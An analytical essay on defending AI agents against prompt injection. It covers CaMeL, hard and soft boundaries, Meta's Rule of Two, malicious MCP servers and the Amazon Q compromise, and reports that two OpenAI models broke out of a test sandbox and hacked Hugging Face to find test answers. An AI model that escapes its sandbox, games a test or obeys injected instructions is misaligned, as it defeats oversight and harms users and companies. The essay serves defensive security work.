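In 2025 Google DeepMind published a design called CaMeL that works more like the fix for SQL injection. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts the values the program needs, such as an address. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks that record against a set of rules before calling any tool. A malicious email therefore can't add a step to the program, though it can still supply a false address.

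In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that CaMeL broke with two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". Bargury called it "excellent work", but thought it was a mistake to hope, more widely, that a trustworthy model could be kept clean. Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026) explains that CaMeL's guarantees hold even if the model is easy to fool, so that criticism doesn't fully apply to it. Bargury wrote in July 2025 that strict limits can't work inside a model but can work in the software around it. His claim that injection can't be patched is therefore about models, and CaMeL is compatible with it.

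CaMeL may ask the user to confirm actions so often that the user stops reading the requests, although labelling data well reduces their number. It also works best when the software can fix the plan before anything reads the documents, which rules out a request such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox". *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) offers several other designs with "provable resistance" to injection, but they achieve it by preventing agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks, as Willison (2025) notes in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. None of these designs corrects false information in a document. If Copilot took a supplier's account number from an attacker's email, a fixed plan would still deliver the wrong number.

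### Could training make models resistant enough?

AI companies also train models to resist prompt injection. One method, Instruction Hierarchy, teaches a model to rank its developer's instructions above its user's, and both above anything it finds in a document. In 2026 Bargury described safety training as the AI browsers' main protection. He has stated the case for it himself, which is that the labs are trying to build an AI that can solve any problem, including recognising an attacker's orders, and that scores on resistance tests are rising. But he replies that these defences work most of the time, and "Hackers don’t care about what happens most of the time."

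At an OpenAI security conference in May 2025, Bargury asked how people should deploy agents when even 99.999% resistance to prompt injection would not stop attackers. According to his notes on mbgsec, which he warned were imperfect, the OpenAI speaker believed some of the company's research could solve the problem completely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less hopeful when Miessler asked him that year, and said a solution would need a fundamental advance in computer science.

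Models differ in how easily they fall for injections. In a simulated marketplace of AI agents trading with one another, Microsoft researchers found smaller models such as GPT-4o significantly vulnerable, and contrasted them with frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. But successful attacks on current products continued through 2026. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP called injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July four research teams broke AI agents within ten days.

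None of this settles whether resistance could become good enough for a particular job. Bargury tends to move from "no model can be perfectly resistant" to "attackers will get their way", but the second claim also depends on how often an attacker can try and what a success is worth. Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says that blocking 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security, and simple arithmetic supports this. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the model resists 99.999% of attempts, an attacker who makes 10,000 still has about a 10% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a vendor may notice thousands of strange emails.

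Few people would mind a one-in-ten chance of a spoiled restaurant recommendation, but most companies would worry about the same chance of losing a customer database. The OpenAI speaker made a similar distinction, telling Bargury that people should not deploy agents that can do real harm. Two months later, OpenAI gave ChatGPT its own browser, and Altman spent half of his launch post warning people not to use it for anything sensitive.

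## What does he tell organisations to do, and does it work?

Bargury responded to that launch a day later with an essay that Zenity Labs reposted. He divided the protections for AI agents into soft boundaries, which depend on the model's behaviour, and hard boundaries, which ordinary software enforces whatever the model does. He wrote that "the solution is simple" and then broke off mid-sentence, apparently as a joke. His practical advice comes mostly from talks, blog notes and interviews.

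### Soft and hard boundaries

A developer can build a soft boundary by instructing the model in its system prompt never to send files to strangers, by training it to refuse, or by having a second model check each incoming document and remove any hidden orders. Bargury grants that these measures are useful. They are easy to add and work in open settings such as the web, where nobody can list in advance everything an agent will meet, but they work only most of the time. Bargury quotes the security tester Jason Haddix on a client who had paid an "exorbitant amount" for guardrails and advice on installing them, and whose guardrails were bypassed in 20 minutes.

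A virtual machine is one example of a hard boundary. It gives a program a simulated computer of its own so that the program can't touch the files on the real one. Another example is an Amazon tool that can prove that no route, direct or indirect, leads from a company's private storage to the public internet. Such guarantees require full knowledge of the system, so hard boundaries work best inside a single company's products. They fail when the software has a bug.

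Copilot shows the difference between a hard boundary and a soft one. In 2024, Bargury's team spent a long time finding out whether a document that Copilot had retrieved could trigger a web search. It could, and search terms can carry private text out of a company. Bargury wrote that Microsoft could have used a separate agent to read documents, one that couldn't start a web search. Suppose a stranger emails that agent an instruction to search the web for the contents of a contract. The agent may be completely fooled, but the software has no search function to run for it, so the contract stays inside the company. With a soft boundary, the agent would still have the search tool and an instruction not to misuse it.

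With this design, the agent can still give its user a false answer. If the software passes that answer to another agent that can search the web, it may pass on the stranger's orders too. A user who wants to compare an internal report with today's news will have to do part of the work by hand.

### How well have hard boundaries held?

Bargury gave three examples from existing products in his essay, and after each he added "Until someone finds a bypass." Salesforce Einstein displayed customer records without passing them to the model, so text planted in a record could not reach the model. Copilot did not display images, so it could not leak data through an image's web address. ChatGPT displayed an image only after checking that the user had supplied its address.

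Researchers found ways around all three kinds of limit. Within three weeks, Bargury's own team presented the AgentFlayer attacks, which took over Einstein and sent keys out of ChatGPT in an invisible image. The Einstein attack affected only customers who had enabled an action from Salesforce's library, as he noted on mbgsec, so the limit may have held for everyone else. His reading list for an October 2025 talk, mbgsec's *Make Real Progress In Security From AI*, includes Aim Labs' bypass of Copilot's image filter and Noma's bypass of the filter in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents.

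He answers that the two kinds of boundary fail differently. Engineers can find and fix software bugs, and can prove some programs correct, but when a soft boundary lets an attack through, there is no bug to fix. Perplexity's experience with its Comet browser supports his view. One of Bargury's colleagues at Zenity wrote that, in one test, Comet warned its user about the theft of local files only after the files were gone. Perplexity then blocked access to local files in code, and when Zenity found a way past the block in January 2026, Perplexity patched it the same day.

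Repairs don't solve everything, though. OpenAI successfully blocked Atlas from pressing Amazon's purchase button, but the block covered only that action, so the attacker got the order placed through Amazon's shopping assistant instead.

Agents may also find the bugs themselves. Gordon (2026) reports in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round* that two OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment, found a flaw that gave them internet access, and hacked into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and no outside attacker had told them to do this. The environment failed because of a software flaw, which is how Bargury says hard boundaries fail. But his argument is strongest if engineers can fix bugs faster than anyone exploits them, and that becomes harder when the agent inside the boundary is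 skilled at hacking.

### The cost to usefulness

Bargury admits that hard boundaries make agents less useful, and compares setting them to a surgeon removing a whole organ out of caution. The browser company Brave accepts this loss of usefulness and deliberately restricts what its assistant, Leo, can do. Other vendors have loosened their restrictions under market pressure. Anthropic was once reluctant to let Claude browse the web, Microsoft stripped out links that Copilot had written, and OpenAI kept its web-browsing agent, Operator, in a separate experimental interface. Bargury wrote that all of these limits had gone by July 2025.

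The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* suggests combining hard limits with AI filters so that agents stay useful. Bargury does not object to the filters as an extra layer. The security company Sophos found that no mainstream programming agent, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, had adopted designs such as CaMeL.

Much of Bargury's strongest advice is for vendors, because a company that buys Copilot can't rebuild it. Customers can still decide which data, tools and accounts an agent gets.

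### Meta's "Agents Rule of Two"

Meta's Agents Rule of Two is a simple test for making that decision. An agent should have at most two of three properties: it handles untrusted content, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. The rule builds on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

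Bargury wrote "Hard boundaries becoming popular!" in his notes on the proposal, mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two*. He was pleased that Meta described prompt injection as unsolved, and added that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said it could be fixed. He particularly liked the examples in which Meta restricted an ability without removing it. A travel assistant that reads the web and has access to its user's private details may open only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it has composed itself, and must ask before it books anything. A browser agent starts without the user's logged-in sessions, so there are no logged-in accounts for a malicious page to exploit.

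His main doubt was about email. Meta's example treats spam as untrusted and the inbox as private, but spam and private mail arrive in the same mailbox, and Bargury asked how the software is supposed to tell them apart. Read strictly, the rule would stop any agent that reads its user's mail from sending a reply on its own. He also thought it would be very difficult to filter code by author, as Meta suggests, because most code changes are unsigned. And he asked whether "changing things" includes changing an agent's own notes, where the planted memories in ChatGPT were stored.

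The rule would not have prevented Sharbat's bank-details attack, which needed only two of the properties. Copilot had to read untrusted text and private text, but it didn't have to send or change anything.

### Planning for a hijacked agent

In his comments on SC Media's report from Black Hat, Bargury called "assume prompt injection" a "great takeaway". The notes to *The Call Is Coming From Inside the Agent*, his interview on the podcast YAAP, include a version for developers: "build like it will go rogue—because one day it will". A developer who assumes this asks how much a hijacked agent could do and how quickly the company would notice.

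Bargury describes a hijacked assistant as a "malicious insider". In Security Magazine's *Prioritizing security while adopting AI agents* (2025), he explained that outsiders can send an email or a Teams message that "ends up being internal data". Agents inside the company then act on it for their users. Companies already limit the damage a dishonest employee can do, starting with a personal login and access only to what the job requires. The Copilot Studio bots that ran on their makers' logins had neither. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) advises companies to give every agent an ID and an owner, write down its purpose and monitor what it does. A separate identity lets a company restrict an agent to reading one database and cut it off without locking out a person, but it doesn't prevent an injection.

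An agent connects to outside tools through small programs called MCP servers, and a malicious one can steal data and feed the agent instructions. Bargury's October 2025 reading list includes two cases of MCP malware and Zenity's registry of servers. The first confirmed malicious server, postmark-mcp, secretly added a recipient to every email that agents sent through it, according to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025).

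Checking a server once, before installation, is not enough. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that offered harmless text formatting and summaries until an agent had used it three times. The server then changed its instructions to tell the agent to look for passwords and access keys. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), recommends blocking any new ability that a connected tool acquires until the tool's owner has reviewed it. To catch a server like the one in *Deadbugz*, the software would have to compare the tool's descriptions every time the agent used it.

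The podcast notes also list keeping logs, recording the agent's reasoning and searching for root causes. Logs may not explain why an agent acted, but they can show which files it opened and where it sent them, which a company needs to know first after a breach. OpenAI's guide adds that the log should record who started the task, what approvals the agent received and what actually changed.

Bargury has also worked on shared references for defenders. His GenAI Attacks Matrix catalogues techniques for attacking AI assistants and agents. He is a core contributor to MITRE ATLAS, a larger public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which OpenAI's guide recommends for planning tests. At OWASP he co-leads AIVSS, a system for scoring the severity of AI flaws, and his reading list includes OWASP's Agent Observability Standard for recording what agents do. Security teams can use these references to check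 which attacks their defences cover and decide what to fix first, but the references don't block attacks by themselves.

In the summary of his PleaseFix talk, Bargury counts human review among the hard boundaries that made AI browsers more difficult to attack, but he says his team found ways past those boundaries. So he treats human review as a real obstacle that companies shouldn't rely on alone. Others are more sceptical. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who click through requests without reading them create "the illusion of oversight", and the analysts Montenegro and Ashley (2026), in *RSAC 2026*, call reliance on human intervention an unscalable band-aid.

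Approval probably works best when requests are rare and show exactly what will happen. Even then, the approver has to check the facts. In the bank-details attack, an employee would have had little reason to check them because a genuine document was cited.

### Who is responsible for what?

Bargury holds vendors responsible for how an agent is built. He wrote of the ChatGPT attack that "a layperson has no way to protect themselves". He leaves customers responsible for the agents they build, the data they connect and the access they grant. Zenity goes further in an article on Copilot agents, describing an "implicitly shared responsibility model" in which Microsoft's customers must secure the agents as well as their users and data. Zenity sells security to those customers, so this view suits its business.

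OpenAI's guide is close to Bargury's position on the technical questions. It calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and advises that a model's checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. It also recommends placing each control near the harm it is meant to prevent, for example by having the payment system enforce the spending limit. By that principle, Amazon's checkout was the best place to stop the Atlas order.

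The guide also covers agents that make mistakes without an attacker. In its example, an agent that processes invoices detects that a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are permitted, but nobody has authorised the agent to sign a new contract. The guide tells companies to grant authority for a particular task and to make the agent stop and ask when the task expands beyond that. If something goes wrong, they must both stop the agent and cancel its access, because a login the agent has already passed to another service may keep working.

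OpenAI and Bargury differ more on who should be responsible for security. According to the guide, whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". When a provider such as OpenAI runs the agent, the provider secures the service, and the customer decides what the agent may access and when it needs approval. All seven items on the closing checklist are tasks for the customer.

That division is reasonable for an agent that a company builds itself. It is less fair for a finished product such as Atlas, because the customer can withhold data from it but can't change how it handles a stranger's comment on a web page. The guide acknowledges that parts of a provider's system may be "opaque" to customers, and suggests finding out what evidence the provider can supply.

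### Zenity's interest in the answer

Zenity makes money from the problem that Bargury publicises. In August 2026, the month of the PleaseFix talk, it raised $125 million from investors including Norwest and SoftBank Vision Fund 2, bringing its total funding to $185 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Zenity bags $125M in funding to build the security layer* (2026). It had 230 employees and had tripled its revenue in each of the previous two years, according to Gordon and Globes' *Israeli AI security co Zenity raises $125m* (2026). On 3 December, F5, which sells networking and security software, announced that it would buy Zenity for about $700 million. F5 expects to complete the purchase by April 2027, according to Deutscher's *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (2026).

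Zenity now uses Bargury's vocabulary to sell its products. Its *The Runtime Boundary for Autonomous AI* advertises a product called Boundaries, which checks each action an agent takes against the customer's rules and can block the action or shut the agent down. In Enterprise Security Tech's *Zenity Plugs the Security Gap in Microsoft’s Booming Agentic AI Ecosystem*, Bargury promotes "hard boundaries" for agents built with Microsoft's tools, and a Microsoft executive praises the product. Microsoft is therefore both Zenity's business partner and a frequent target of its research.

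Some of what Zenity sells is soft by Bargury's own definition. A rule that blocks every email to an outside address is a hard boundary. But Deutscher reports that Zenity also uses AI models to catch malicious activity, and its chief executive, Ben Kliger, told Gordon that it looks for agents "deviating from their intent". Software can misjudge an agent's intent, so a buyer should ask which of the product's rules would still hold if an attacker fooled every model involved.

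Outside critics have complained about the industry in general more than about Bargury. Raynovich (2026), in *Key Trends From RSAC*, wrote that vendors and investors were "eating this up" as fears about agents created new kinds of product to sell. Montenegro and Ashley found that confusing AI marketing made it harder for even sophisticated buyers to judge a product's value. A company in Zenity's position has reason to publish its most alarming results and little reason to publish failed attacks. But companies can follow much of Bargury's advice without buying anything, for example by taking away an agent's tool or login.

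People with no stake in Zenity have reached similar conclusions. Bargury's colleague at Zenity notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises designers to use deterministic safeguards to limit what a model can do, and not just to try to keep malicious text away from it. The same colleague first came across the idea of soft and hard limits for agents in an article by Idan Habler, so the distinction isn't Bargury's alone. Real attackers created the malicious MCP servers.

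On mbgsec, Bargury reconstructed the July 2025 compromise of Amazon Q, Amazon's programming assistant, using GH Archive, a public record of activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 13 July an attacker added a malicious prompt to the project, then changed the packaging script to fetch the prompt only when Amazon built a version for release. Amazon published the altered version on 17 July and replaced it about 31 hours later. The planted code was written to start the assistant with permission to use every tool and without asking the user anything. Amazon later confirmed that the attacker had used a stolen access token.

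Bargury's timeline records no damage to users. The attacker got in by tampering with the software, so the case is weak evidence about the danger from strangers' emails, but it shows that someone outside the research world thought an agent's access was worth taking over. It also shows that protecting an agent includes protecting the code that starts it. By 26 July the attacker's account and code had disappeared from GitHub. Bargury could still describe them because he had looked at the code the day before and the archive had kept its own record. A company that wants to investigate its agents likewise needs logs that an intruder can't delete.
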